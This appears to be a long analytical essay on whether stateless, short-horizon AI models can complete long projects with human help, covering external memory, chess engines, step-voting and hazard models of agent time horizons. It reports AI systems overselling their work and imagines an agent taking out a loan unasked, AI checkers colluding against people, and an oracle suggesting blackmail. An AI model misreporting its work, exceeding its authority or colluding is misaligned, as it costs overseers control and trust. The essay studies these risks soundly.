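In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo imagined an agent trained on scientific experiments that last a few hours or days. It becomes very good at finding patterns in the data, but when someone runs it for a month, it forgets what it is doing, much as GPT-3 lost coherence in long texts, because nobody trained it in the specific skill of long-term memory. This is the kind of system Barak and Edelman hoped for, very capable but with a short horizon. Earlier in the discussion, Ngo had drawn a contrast much like theirs between mathematics, which seemed to him mostly a matter of recognising patterns, and the work of a chief executive, which requires motivation, long-term memory and coherence over long periods.

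Ngo thought a system could have more or less ability to act on the world, depending on its training data. Yudkowsky focused more on the machinery needed to have any such ability. He said that asking people in the sixteenth century for one mRNA vaccine isn't very different from asking them for a million. If he was right, an agent that can plan for three days may already have most of what it needs to plan for three months. It mainly lacks a record of what happened earlier, which a person with a notebook can provide.

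In a write-up later that month, Ngo gave a reason to expect the limit to last. He thought most of the danger comes from rewarding agents for achieving long-term goals in rich environments, and that this was a long way off, mainly because real-world feedback is so slow. A developer training a model on how new bakeries turn out would have to wait six months for each round of results, however many bakeries it followed at once. Yudkowsky didn't expect artificial environments, the obvious substitute, to be a serious bottleneck, because posing a hard problem takes less effort than solving it.

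Ngo also compared an AI that had only learned to answer questions with a chimpanzee trying to do science. Each would have some general intelligence but no preparation for the task. The AI researcher Beth Barnes was unconvinced, because she thought predicting the world was probably much closer to influencing it than surviving among chimpanzees is to doing science. The discussion under *Mechanism 1* supports her to some extent. One reply there is that language models have a reasonable understanding of how the world changes over long periods, even though they are trained only to predict the next word. So a chatbot could know a great deal about why bakeries fail in their second year without having any aim for this bakery.

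### Keeping control in practice

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also expect people to stay in charge. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and predict that more and more human work will consist of specifying tasks for AI systems and monitoring them. Companies can keep control without having a person approve every output, by auditing a system, limiting what it can access and installing automatic shut-offs. They think a system would normally have to perform well in less important work before anyone gave it power over anything important. Like Barak and Edelman, they doubt that superhuman intelligence would bring a large advantage in forecasting or persuasion.

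The baker's chatbot fits this view, since it can't spend her money. But some commenters on Barak and Edelman's essay expected people's control to weaken as they relied more on AI. One asked how easily a human with an AI advisor would turn into an "AI with a human peripheral". Another suggested that an AI could use a person as a front, and that plenty of people would volunteer if it brought them wealth and status. A commenter also worried that people might need AI to check the work of other AI, and that the checkers could turn against them too. Edelman asked whether this worry depended on the checkers having long-term goals of their own that would lead them to cooperate.

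A checker that is biased toward pleasing its user could approve bad work for years without any plan, and the person relying on it would still lose the ability to judge each step.

Barak and Edelman mention a precedent that is awkward for their view. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of people and chess programs consistently beat programs playing alone. Major tournaments for such teams seem to have stopped, presumably because the people would now add nothing. The goal in chess is fixed, whereas the baker can always change hers. But if a person only checks the quality of each move, a good enough program will make that check worthless.

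Difficulty in checking already causes trouble. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* complains that AI systems oversell their work. It describes often giving them very hard tasks whose results take real effort to check, and letting agents run for a long time unattended. It suggests that working this way makes such problems both more common and more visible. This is one heavy user's experience, but it is what we would expect from the test.

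### What long-running agents have changed

In 2022, Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions, had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. That is no longer true, since developers now routinely use it to train models that write code and operate computers. METR's 27-hour horizon would have been hard to imagine then. By Barak and Edelman's own argument about dead ends, performance on long tasks can improve quickly. If the risk at each step falls from 5% to 0.1%, the chance of getting through 100 steps rises from 0.6% to 90%. In 2021, the AI researcher Carl Shulman, commenting on Ngo's write-up, suggested that lower error rates per step could bring disproportionate gains in programming, management and strategy.

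They also expected a model to have most of its abilities before it started a job. By their estimate, a worker takes in about two million tokens a year, so training on a trillion tokens equals 500,000 years of reading. (They wrote five million, which seems to be a slip.) That expectation still describes a model's weights well, but an agent can now keep what it learns on the job in files. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* argues that add-on memory systems already work well enough to create new alignment problems in competent agents. These systems could supply what Ngo's agent lacked.

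The claim about short-term training has held up for pretraining, in which a model only learns to predict text. According to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, pretraining has continued to produce predictors rather than agents, even as models have grown much larger. The paper's author now puts the risk from pretraining at 1–5%, down from 5–10%. However, reinforcement learning on long tasks, where the reward may come at the end of a day's work, can favour a step that looks bad at first but improves the final result. This gives a model practice in sacrificing one step for a later one within a task, but not in sacrificing one user's session for the next.

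Barak and Edelman's definition of a short-term goal doesn't depend on the state of AI in 2022. A 27-hour software task still counts as short-term if someone can run the program and see whether it works. Better models also don't remove the limits that chaos puts on forecasting. The test of whether a person can judge each step still makes sense, but it gets harder to pass as models do more between checks. The baker can judge advice about a single oven. If she gave an agent access to her email and bank account and found two weeks later that it had taken out a loan, signed a lease and ordered equipment, she would have to judge dozens of steps at once, and she might not be able to afford to undo them.

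## Which parts of planning the model must still have

A person who comes back with notes can make up for a model's missing memory, but planning takes more than memory. Researchers were studying how much of the rest can also be handled outside the model long before useful chatbots existed, and the question is partly mathematical.

### A cart with one bit of memory

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. A *memoryless* policy $\pi$ uses only the present observation $o_t$:

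$$a_t = \pi(o_t)$$

*Learning Policies with External Memory* (Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, 1999) gives the example of a cart on a line of five stops. The cart has to drive from an unloading point at the left end to a loading point at the right end, and then back. At the three middle stops it should go right when empty and left when loaded, but its sensors don't show whether it is loaded. If it always goes right at those stops, it never gets back, and if it always goes left, it never reaches the load.

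Tossing a coin at each middle stop would eventually get the cart home, but the round trip would average 32 moves instead of 8. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey of the field, notes that random choices can improve a memoryless policy, although finding the best policy of this kind is NP-hard (roughly, the computation needed is likely to grow very quickly with the size of the problem).

Peshkin and colleagues instead give the cart one bit of memory outside the policy, which it can read and change. Four rules are then enough:

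| Observation | Bit before | Move | Bit after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unloading point | Either | Right | 1 |
| Middle stop | 1 | Right | 1 |
| Middle stop | 0 | Left | 0 |
| Loading point | Either | Left | 0 |

The same trick works for any controller with a finite memory. Suppose the controller remembers $m_t$, and uses one function to choose its action and another to update its memory:

$$a_t = g(m_t, o_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = f(m_t, o_t)$$

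Now write $m_t$ on a piece of paper and treat the paper as part of what the policy observes. The policy outputs an action and a new note:

$$\pi(o_t, m_t) = \big(g(m_t, o_t),\ f(m_t, o_t)\big)$$

If the paper starts with the controller's initial memory, the policy's first action and first note match the controller's. The policy then gets the right note at the next step, so its actions and notes keep matching for as long as the task lasts. A note of $L$ bits can represent $2^L$ different memories. With enough bits, the best memoryless policy makes the whole agent behave optimally.

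Peshkin and colleagues compare this to writing a grocery list, or leaving a book by the door as a reminder to take it to work. The note doesn't have to be written, as long as it changes what the agent observes later.

The construction moves only $m_t$ outside the policy. The policy still contains $f$, which decides what to record, and $g$, which decides how to act on it. When a person keeps the notes, she takes over $f$, and the guarantee then holds only if she records everything $g$ needs. Training may also not find a good policy even if one exists. According to *The act of remembering* (2020), earlier attempts to train agents with external memories gave poor results mainly because of the type of memory they used, and agents could learn to use memories with a better structure. Language models probably learn to use external memory more easily, since their training text contains many notes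 that people wrote for later use.

### How far notes can take a language model

A model that can read only a limited length of text is equivalent to a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of internal configurations. Such a machine can't do some computations, such as checking whether the brackets match in expressions nested to any depth. Schuurmans (2023) showed in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that an external memory removes this limit. He connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google language model, to a memory that stores text under labels and, without changing the model's weights, used the pair to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any algorithm.

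A simple program runs the loop:

1. It fetches the next prompt from a memory slot named "op".
2. It fills in any stored values that the prompt refers to.
3. It sends the prompt to the model, which replies with new values to store, including the name of the next prompt.
4. It saves these values and starts again, unless "op" now contains the word "halt".

The machine Schuurmans simulated has 15 states and two symbols, so the model has to handle only 30 combinations of state and symbol correctly. He could therefore prove that the simulation works by checking a finite set of prompts, even though nobody fully understands how the model behaves on other text.

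A patient person with a notebook could do the program's job, which Schuurmans limited to simple pattern matching so that nobody could credit the result to clever processing outside the model. In the follow-up, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), he and his co-authors still count the need for that outside program as a weakness and obtain universality without adding a memory. A baker who decides which letter matters and leaves out the rest does far more than match patterns, so if she and a chatbot solve a problem together, we can't use the theorem to divide the credit between them.

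The model in Schuurmans's proof did no planning. Schuurmans wrote the prompts that make up the algorithm, and the model evaluated a series of if-then statements. The result shows that a stateless model can take part in an indefinitely long computation, but not that any model would come up with a useful one.

### Chess, one move at a time

In the comments on Raemon's dialogue about an oracle that plans a cure for cancer, someone considered how an oracle should answer if asked how to beat a chess grandmaster. It couldn't list a reply to every possible move, so a sensible plan would be to play a particular opening move, look at the board, and ask for another plan.

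The person at the board only needs to move the pieces and report the position. The oracle can forget the game after every answer, because the position contains nearly everything that matters about the moves so far. A photograph of the board would leave out a few facts, such as whether a player has lost the right to castle by moving the king. The standard notation for positions includes castling rights but not how often the same position has occurred, which matters because a game is drawn when a position occurs three times.

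In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained almost exactly this kind of player. They took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, which produced about 15 billion estimates. They then trained a 270-million-parameter neural network to predict the estimate from the position and the move. To play, the program scores each legal move and picks the best, without explicitly searching through later moves. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also fully solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, most of which need several correct moves in sequence.

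Yudkowsky's example of the cat left open whether training can build foresight into a choice based only on the present. It can in chess, where Stockfish searched ahead to produce the training data and the network learned to imitate the results without running Stockfish's search. The network may still do some looking ahead within its layers. Small businesses have no equivalent of Stockfish, so nobody can label billions of business decisions with reliable estimates of how they will turn out.

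The missing history caused two problems. The program couldn't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time, so the researchers added a check that scores such a move as a draw. It also sometimes drew or even lost from positions that it was winning easily. Every forced checkmate scored 100%, whether it was three moves away or five, and with no record of its last move, the program could keep switching between different ways to win. The researchers fixed this by letting Stockfish choose when all of the top five moves scored above 99%.

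Either memory or a better score would have stopped the program's dithering. If the score had correctly counted the moves left until checkmate, each move would have brought the win closer. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (Seven, 2026) shows that a player who can force a win in chess can always do so without repeating a position. A policy can therefore stick to a course without remembering it, as long as it keeps rating the next step on that course above the alternatives. If it rates two courses equally, somebody has to write down which one it chose.

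Other commenters wondered whether a book could replace the repeated visits to the oracle. General advice such as "capture towards the centre" applies to many positions, and one commenter thought an ideal book might teach a beginner a hundred such concepts. Another expected Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, to beat the beginner easily anyway, because a reader still has to calculate at the board. Memorising lines doesn't remove that need. Even if the opponent had a 98% chance of following the book at each move, they would follow a 40-move line to the end only 45% of the time. For chess at this level, a note can hold principles, but something still has to evaluate each new position and choose a move.

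In the original comment, an oracle choosing the plan most likely to work might account for the chance that the person will have a heart attack or stop following instructions. So it recommends asking the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realises that the person knows about his affair and loses on purpose. Ruoss and colleagues' program can't suggest this because it can only score legal chess moves. A chatbot can write anything, so it can suggest steps well outside the task its user has in mind.

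In chess, the person sees the board and moves the pieces, while the engine supplies the skill that wins the game. The bakery is different because much of the relevant state never reaches the model, including the clauses of the lease and how much risk the baker is willing to take. The model has to guess these things or ask about them, and the baker has to judge advice it gave without knowing them.

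### Eight parts of planning

The model doesn't strictly have to do any of the planning, since an expert could do it all herself and use the chatbot only to correct her spelling. The table below covers people who don't know how to reach the goal on their own, because that is when a model might be steering the project.

| Part of planning | What a person or a note can supply | What is left for the model |
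| --- | --- | --- |
| Holding the goal | The goal, repeated in every session | Working out what the goal requires now |
| Breaking it down | A list of subtasks from an expert or a manual | Making the list if nobody else can |
| Ordering the steps | A fixed order, if the work is predictable | Changing the order after a surprise |
| Choosing the next step | A choice between options the person understands | Judging options by what they make possible later |
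| Inferring the situation | Observations, documents and answers to questions | Working out what the report omits, or asking |
| Noticing errors | Test results and visible failures | Finding errors the person can't recognise |
| Revising | News that something has gone wrong | Finding a way forward from the present position |
| Knowing when to stop | A finishing condition, or the decision not to return | Nothing, unless the person asks for a judgement |

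*Holding the goal* is easy to move outside the model. *OneDayAgent* (2026) describes a scaffold that does this automatically for long everyday tasks. The scaffold splits a request into an ordered list of subtasks and gives the model one at a time, but keeps the original request as the overall purpose each subtask has to serve. This is meant to keep the agent from drifting from the goal or losing track of its state. A person can hold the goal for the model by starting each session with a sentence about what she wants.

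*Breaking the goal down* is harder to hand over, because a person who can divide an unfamiliar project into sensible pieces already understands much of it. Models may not be especially good at it either. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) argues that they have only a weak tendency to divide work between separate contexts. Neither learning to continue text nor the usual training for agents teaches them to do this. The paper's remedy is to train an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on worked demonstrations. If the order of the pieces doesn't matter, separate calls handle one piece each and other calls combine the results. If the order does matter, each call updates a running state and passes it to the next, much as a person does between sessions.

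*Ordering the steps* in advance can work as well as choosing each one as it comes up. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a comparison between agents that made a complete plan and replanned only when they had to, and agents that reasoned afresh before every action. On well-defined tasks with data and software tools, both kinds of agent were equally accurate, but those with a complete plan used only a half to a third as many tokens. The survey also observes that designers' choice of step-by-step planning tends to depend more on how uncertain the environment is than on how sophisticated the model is. By the same logic, a written plan may be almost as good as ten consultations with the model if nothing unexpected happens.

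The model's own foresight matters most in *choosing the next step*. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) compares language-model agents that score each step with agents that look ahead and evaluate whole paths. Even in fully predictable environments, the agents that scored single steps made short-sighted choices early on and rarely recovered. Keeping several candidate paths open didn't solve the problem. Agents that looked ahead stayed on a correct path for much longer. The chess program succeeds while also scoring single moves, but it learned its scores from billions of searches by Stockfish, and the language models had no such training for their tasks.

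*Inferring the situation* from a partial report has an exact solution on paper. The planner keeps a probability $b_t(s)$ for every possible situation $s$, and after taking action $a_t$ and receiving the report $o_{t+1}$, it updates them:

$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto P(o_{t+1} \mid s') \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)$$

The sum gives the probable results of the action, and the factor in front puts more weight on situations that would explain the report. *Reinforcement Learning* describes a controller built this way as having a perfect memory, but says that choosing the best action from these probabilities is computationally intractable. A stateless model also lacks last week's $b_t$ and must reconstruct it from whatever the person types.

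How much the person has to report depends on the next step. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) includes a test in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. One agent explores the rooms and another carries out the task. The explorer passes on only the name and location of each object, such as an egg on a particular countertop, and this is nearly sufficient. In a shopping task, the report has to summarise candidate products, their prices and their options, so its writer needs some idea of which details will affect the choice. A person describing an unfamiliar problem to a chatbot often doesn't know which details matter, so a good question from the model can be more useful than its advice.

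*Noticing errors* is different from *revising*, because a planner can see that something went wrong without knowing how to fix it. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, agents that looked ahead could recover wherever their first error occurred, while agents that judged single steps usually couldn't recover from an early one. So even when a person tells the model about an error, the model still has to find a way to recover from a position that a better planner might have avoided.

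*Knowing when to stop* is the easiest part of planning to leave to a person, because a stateless chatbot does nothing until that person returns. A written stopping condition, such as "until the shop opens", also works, though some goals, such as growing a business, have no natural end.

### Two tests with the plan supplied

An agent can fail a long task because its plan was bad or because it made a mistake while following a good one. Researchers can distinguish these causes by giving the agent a plan.

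*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks the shortest solution takes $2^D - 1$ moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero beyond that.

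The researchers' system, MAKER, makes a fresh call to a model for every move. Each call receives the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new positions, which a program passes to the next call. The standard method for an even number of disks alternates between moving the smallest disk and making the only legal move with another disk, so the previous move, like the cart's bit, shows the model which kind of move comes next.

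To catch mistakes, the system asks for the same move several times until one answer is $k$ votes ahead. If a single answer is right with probability $p$, and all the wrong votes go to one alternative, the vote picks the right move with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

If one answer in a thousand is wrong, requiring a lead of two votes would give about a 35% chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake, and requiring a lead of three would give a 99.9% chance. The system also throws away answers that are very long or in the wrong format, since these tend to come from confused reasoning. With a lead of three and GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, it made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

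No model call in the experiment had to plan ahead, because the researchers put the strategy in every prompt. This is strong evidence that a model that plans nothing can complete a very long project if it is given a complete plan and the full state at each step. Meyerson and colleagues say that they tested execution and not "insights", their word for coming up with ideas, plans and strategies. They also took for granted what counts as a single step.

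However, a model could have supplied the plan, since language models suggest this strategy more often than any other when they are given the puzzle without one. A person could get the plan in one session and feed it into a million others, so the project would follow a model's plan even though no single session both made it and carried it out. Whether this extends beyond puzzles is an open question. A version of the system that also divides up the problem gave promising early results on multiplying large numbers, but the researchers don't know which important problems can't easily be broken down this way.

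Voting among repeated answers works only if the errors differ from one answer to the next. In two runs of GPT-4.1 mini on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step went wrong both times. But a person who asks a chatbot the same business question five times may get the same mistake five times if the mistake comes from the model's training. Many real questions also have several good answers, which makes votes harder to count.

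*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a much easier task. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At every turn it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The task supplies both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so the model only has to carry out the steps and keep the total.

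All but the smallest models in the main test were almost perfect at the first step. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns when it had to answer without reasoning first. The main source of errors was keeping the state up to date. In separate tests of each ingredient, models remained nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers, but their accuracy slowly declined when they had to keep a running total, even without the dictionary.

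Past mistakes made new ones more likely. The researchers edited the history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals and measured accuracy at turn 100. Models did worse the more errors the history contained, and larger models had the same problem. Asking the models to check their earlier totals gave mixed results, partly because they also made mistakes while checking. Cutting the history down to the last few turns did help. Models trained to reason before they answer weren't affected by the errors in their history. They could also do many more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432.

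For some models, a person who starts a new session may do better than one who continues an old conversation. If she types in only the correct total, the model gets the state it needs without the earlier mistakes. This works only if she can tell which total is correct. It also doesn't fix errors that have already had effects in the world, such as an oven that doesn't fit through the door.

Sinha and colleagues show that a model can fail a long task because it loses track, which a careful human carrier can prevent. They tested models from 2025, and today's are much better at long tasks. But adding up numbers is a poor test of whether a model can plan, since a model that keeps a perfect total could still choose the wrong things to add.

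### Tests where the agent makes its own plan

More recent studies suggest that planning becomes a serious problem when nobody supplies the plan. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) analyses more than 3,100 runs by agents based on GPT-5 and Claude 4 models in four domains. As tasks got longer, the number and kinds of failure changed, and two kinds came to dominate: planning errors, such as dividing a task into the wrong subtasks, and memory errors, such as forgetting something important from earlier in the run. A person with good notes could prevent many of the memory errors, but she could prevent the planning errors only if she knew better than the model how to do the task.

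Another language model sorted these failures into types. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it agreed with human judges at 0.84, while the human annotators agreed with one another at 0.61. So the boundary between planning errors and memory errors is somewhat unclear even to people reading the full record of a run.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) tests both choosing a kind of plan and carrying it out. A model first chooses which of four kinds of planning a task needs: following a predefined plan, going step by step, working through a hierarchy of subtasks, or searching among alternatives. A program designed for that kind of plan then guides the agent through it. Agents guided this way succeeded 92% of the time in ALFWorld, compared with 48% for an ordinary agent that writes a plan and then acts. The three models tested did less well at choosing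 the right kind of plan, although a few examples sometimes helped.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the same method raised success only from 36% to 44%. Household tasks in a simulator follow a few familiar patterns, so an agent that sticks to the pattern will usually succeed. Someone fixing unfamiliar code has to find out what is wrong before any plan is much use. The agents still failed at more than half of these tasks, even with a program keeping them to their plans. A person who only kept the notes and followed the steps would probably run into the same limit.

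## How much horizon a person adds and how to measure it

A person who does more than keep notes and follow steps can notice and repair mistakes. How much longer a project she and the model can finish as a result depends on how many of the model's mistakes she catches and how many of her own she adds.

### Mistakes caught and mistakes added

The arithmetic is the same as for Barak and Edelman's dead ends. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it finishes a project of $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. With $p = 0.98$, it finishes a 100-step project 13% of the time. Its time horizon, the project length at which it has a one-half chance of finishing, is about 34 steps.

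Now put a person between the model and the world. She catches and repairs a share $c$ of the model's faults before they do any harm. But at each handover there is also a probability $q$ that she introduces an error, perhaps by miscopying the width of an oven or forgetting the clause in her lease about early deliveries. If both kinds of error are rare, the failure rate per step is about

$$f = (1-p)(1-c) + q$$

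and the pair finishes with probability $(1-f)^n$. With $p = 0.98$, this gives:

| Case | Failure rate per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Steps at which the chance is 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone | 2% | 13% | 34 |
| Person catches 80% of faults and adds none | 0.4% | 67% | 173 |
| Person catches 80% of faults and spoils 1% of handovers | 1.4% | 24% | 49 |

So if she gets one handover in a hundred wrong, she loses most of the benefit. She helps only while $q$ is below $c(1-p)$, here 1.6%. Catching more faults wouldn't help much, because even if she caught all of them, a 1% relay error would limit the pair to about 69 steps.

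A careless helper also becomes more of a burden as models improve. With $p = 0.999$, the model alone would have an even chance of finishing about 693 steps. With the same person, who catches 80% of its faults and spoils 1% of handovers, that would drop to 68 steps.

If she hands something over once every ten steps instead of at every step, her relay error per step falls to 0.1%, and the 50% point rises from 49 steps to 138. This assumes she still catches 80% of the faults when she looks at ten steps at once, which is harder because a fault in the first step may have spoiled the other nine.

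It also matters whether she can undo a mistake. Suppose she recognises every ten-step block that goes wrong and has the model redo it. Each block succeeds 82% of the time, so 100 steps of progress take about 122 steps of work on average, and the pair can finish a project of any length. Programmers can often work this way because they can go back to an earlier version of their code. The baker can't do this with a lease that is already signed.

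Someone with little time should therefore choose carefully where to check. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) treats this as a mathematical problem, in which a person has a fixed number of checks to place in a long AI workflow and wants the result to match her intention at a reasonable cost. A run described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) shows how much placement could matter. An agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only two of them changed anything in the outside world. It renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. Someone who checked the agent's work just before those two actions could have ignored the other 96.

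### Does the risk of failure stay the same?

The formula $p^n$ makes every step equally risky. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that AI agents behave roughly like this on METR's tasks. In his *constant-hazard* model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, where a minute means a minute of work for a skilled human. The chance of succeeding at a task of length $t$ is then

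$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where $h$ is the agent's half-life, and also its 50% time horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's, which is why Ord thought a one-day horizon didn't simply turn into a two-day one.

The half-life $h$ also determines how long a task can be at higher success rates. The limit is about a third of $h$ for 80% success and about a seventieth for 99%. An agent with a 27-hour horizon could do tasks of nearly nine hours with 80% reliability but only 23 minutes with 99%. If a person catches a share $c$ of the faults and adds none, these limits all grow by a factor of $1/(1-c)$. Catching 80% of the faults makes them five times as long, as in the step from 34 to 173.

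Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks that all have to succeed, and that the agents of the time weren't very good at recovering from mistakes. People did better on long tasks than his constant-hazard model predicted. About half of METR's human testers succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half, so the model predicted that only 6% would succeed at 12 hours, but more than 20% did. This may be because people are better at fixing earlier mistakes, in which case a person working with an AI model could supply an ability it lacks. But Ord noted that combining the results of people with different abilities could also produce this pattern.

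The agents didn't fit perfectly either. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, their 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, while a constant hazard implies a factor of about three. The *Weibull* model allows for this by letting the risk change during the task:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

$s$ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant when $k = 1$, falls as the task goes on when $k < 1$, and rises when $k > 1$. A four- to sixfold gap corresponds to a $k$ between about 0.8 and 0.6.

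In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant-hazard model. A new analysis of METR's data had found $k$ below 1 for every AI model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. (With $k$ at 0.37, 22% of the human testers should have succeeded at 12 hours, which is close to what happened.)

If the hazard does fall, a person who catches the same share of faults can add more horizon. Reducing the risk by a share $c$ throughout the task multiplies the 50% horizon by $(1-c)^{-1/k}$. With $k = 0.6$ and $c = 0.8$, the horizon becomes about 15 times as long instead of five. But the model would be less reliable on short tasks. With a 27-hour horizon, its limit for 99% success would be less than two minutes instead of 23 minutes. Ord points out that METR's own curve fits the data about equally well and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long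 as the Weibull model does. So we can't tell from these data how often a person would have to check work that needs to be right 99% of the time.

It isn't even clear that the hazard falls within a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a curve like METR's can't establish this, however precisely researchers measure it. For example, an agent could have a constant hazard within every task, but at every task length have a half-life of one hour on the hard half of the tasks and 16 hours on the easy half. It would succeed at 73% of one-hour tasks and 25% of 16-hour tasks. A single half-life that matched the first figure would predict less than 1% at 16 hours. The hazard would therefore seem to fall, because nearly all the successes at 16 hours would come from the easy tasks. When Zhao simulated agents with a constant hazard on tasks of varying difficulty, a Weibull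 fit gave a $k$ of 0.53.

Running each task twice helps to distinguish hazards that differ between tasks from a hazard that changes during a task. If each task has its own constant hazard, the chance that both runs of a task of length $t$ succeed equals the chance that one run of length $2t$ succeeds. A departure from this pattern would be evidence that the hazard changes during a task, but only if the first steps of a long task are as easy as they would be as a separate short task.

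Zhao tested this condition in four experiments with two openly available reasoning models, and it did not hold in any of them. When asked for twice as many steps, the models became less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. The largest part of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists in their prompts. A person might therefore help by giving the model one short piece of the project and only the information that piece requires. This would raise $p$ rather than catch faults, and a test that measured only the final result couldn't distinguish the two.

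### The 19-hour horizon in Claude chats

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), published by Claude's developer, compares real-world chats with less interactive use. It covers a million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, and a million records from its API (the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude). The data come from one week in November 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 accounted for most of the use.

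| Setting | Task length at 50% success |
| --- | --- |
| METR's software tasks | About 2 hours |
| API use | 3.5 hours |
| Claude.ai chats | About 19 hours |

Adding a person to the loop seems to have made the model's horizon five to ten times as long, but how far to trust that estimate depends on the method used to get it.

They asked Claude to estimate how long each task would take a competent professional without AI, and to judge whether it had completed the task. They sorted the records by type of work, using O*NET, an American database of what each occupation involves. Then they fitted a straight line to the success rates:

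$$\text{success rate} = a - b \times \text{hours of human work}$$

The horizon is the task length at which the line reaches 50% success. In the API data, success fell from around 60% for tasks under an hour to about 45% for tasks of five hours or more, so the line crossed 50% within the range of the data. Success fell much more slowly in the chats, and Appel and colleagues had to extrapolate to get a horizon of 19 hours.

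Because the line is so flat, small errors in judging success change the estimated horizon a lot. The average chat involved a task of 3.1 hours, and Claude judged 67% of chats successful. A line that passes near this point and reaches 50% at 19 hours drops by only about one percentage point per hour. If Claude's judgements were five points too generous, the true horizon would be about 14 hours. The API estimate is also uncertain. Claude judged just 49% of all API records successful, although the average task was only 1.7 hours long, which is hard to reconcile with a 50% horizon of 3.5 hours. This is probably because the researchers fitted the line to types of work rather than to individual records, and another reasonable choice might have given quite a different estimate.

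Appel and colleagues used Claude as the judge and compared its judgements with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts. They present the measures as right in direction rather than exact. Claude also had only the transcript, so it could tell that the baker received a sensible budget but not that the bank turned it down.

The 19 hours also don't include any return visits. Each record is one conversation, so the baker's ten sessions would count as ten separate tasks. The figure therefore covers people steering a model during a conversation, but not people bringing a project back to it weeks later.

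Appel and colleagues give two possible reasons for the gap between the chats and the API. Chat users can break a complex task into smaller steps and correct the model after each reply. They also choose which tasks to bring and may avoid those they expect the model to fail, whereas METR gives every model a fixed set.

Suppose correcting the model were the whole explanation. With a constant hazard and no relay errors, going from 3.5 hours to 19 requires

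$$c = 1 - \frac{3.5}{19} \approx 0.82$$

so users would have to catch and repair about 82% of the model's faults. Other assumptions change the answer considerably:

| Assumption | Share of faults users must catch |
| --- | --- |
| Constant hazard, no relay errors | 82% |
| The same, but users add one error for every ten the model makes | 92% |
| The same as the first row, but choosing suitable tasks already doubles the horizon | 63% |
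| Weibull model with $k = 0.6$, no relay errors | 64% |

All of these treat API use as the model working without a person, which is only roughly right. An API record is a single prompt and reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange. A reply that Claude judged a failure may have been a useful first draft that someone later fixed.

A person can't catch 82% of faults without looking at 82% of the work, even if she spots every fault in what she reads. This is manageable in a chat, where she probably reads most of the replies, but it gets much harder when agents do the work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Reading 82% of it would take about two days out of five. Instead, employees have started to build tools that help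 them see what the agents are doing.

Choosing suitable tasks, on the other hand, could easily produce a large gap. A translator might need 19 hours for a long manual in which no page is harder than the first. A model that can translate one page can probably translate them all, and a user who has seen it translate one will give it the whole manual. The model's horizon would then look long even if the user corrected nothing.

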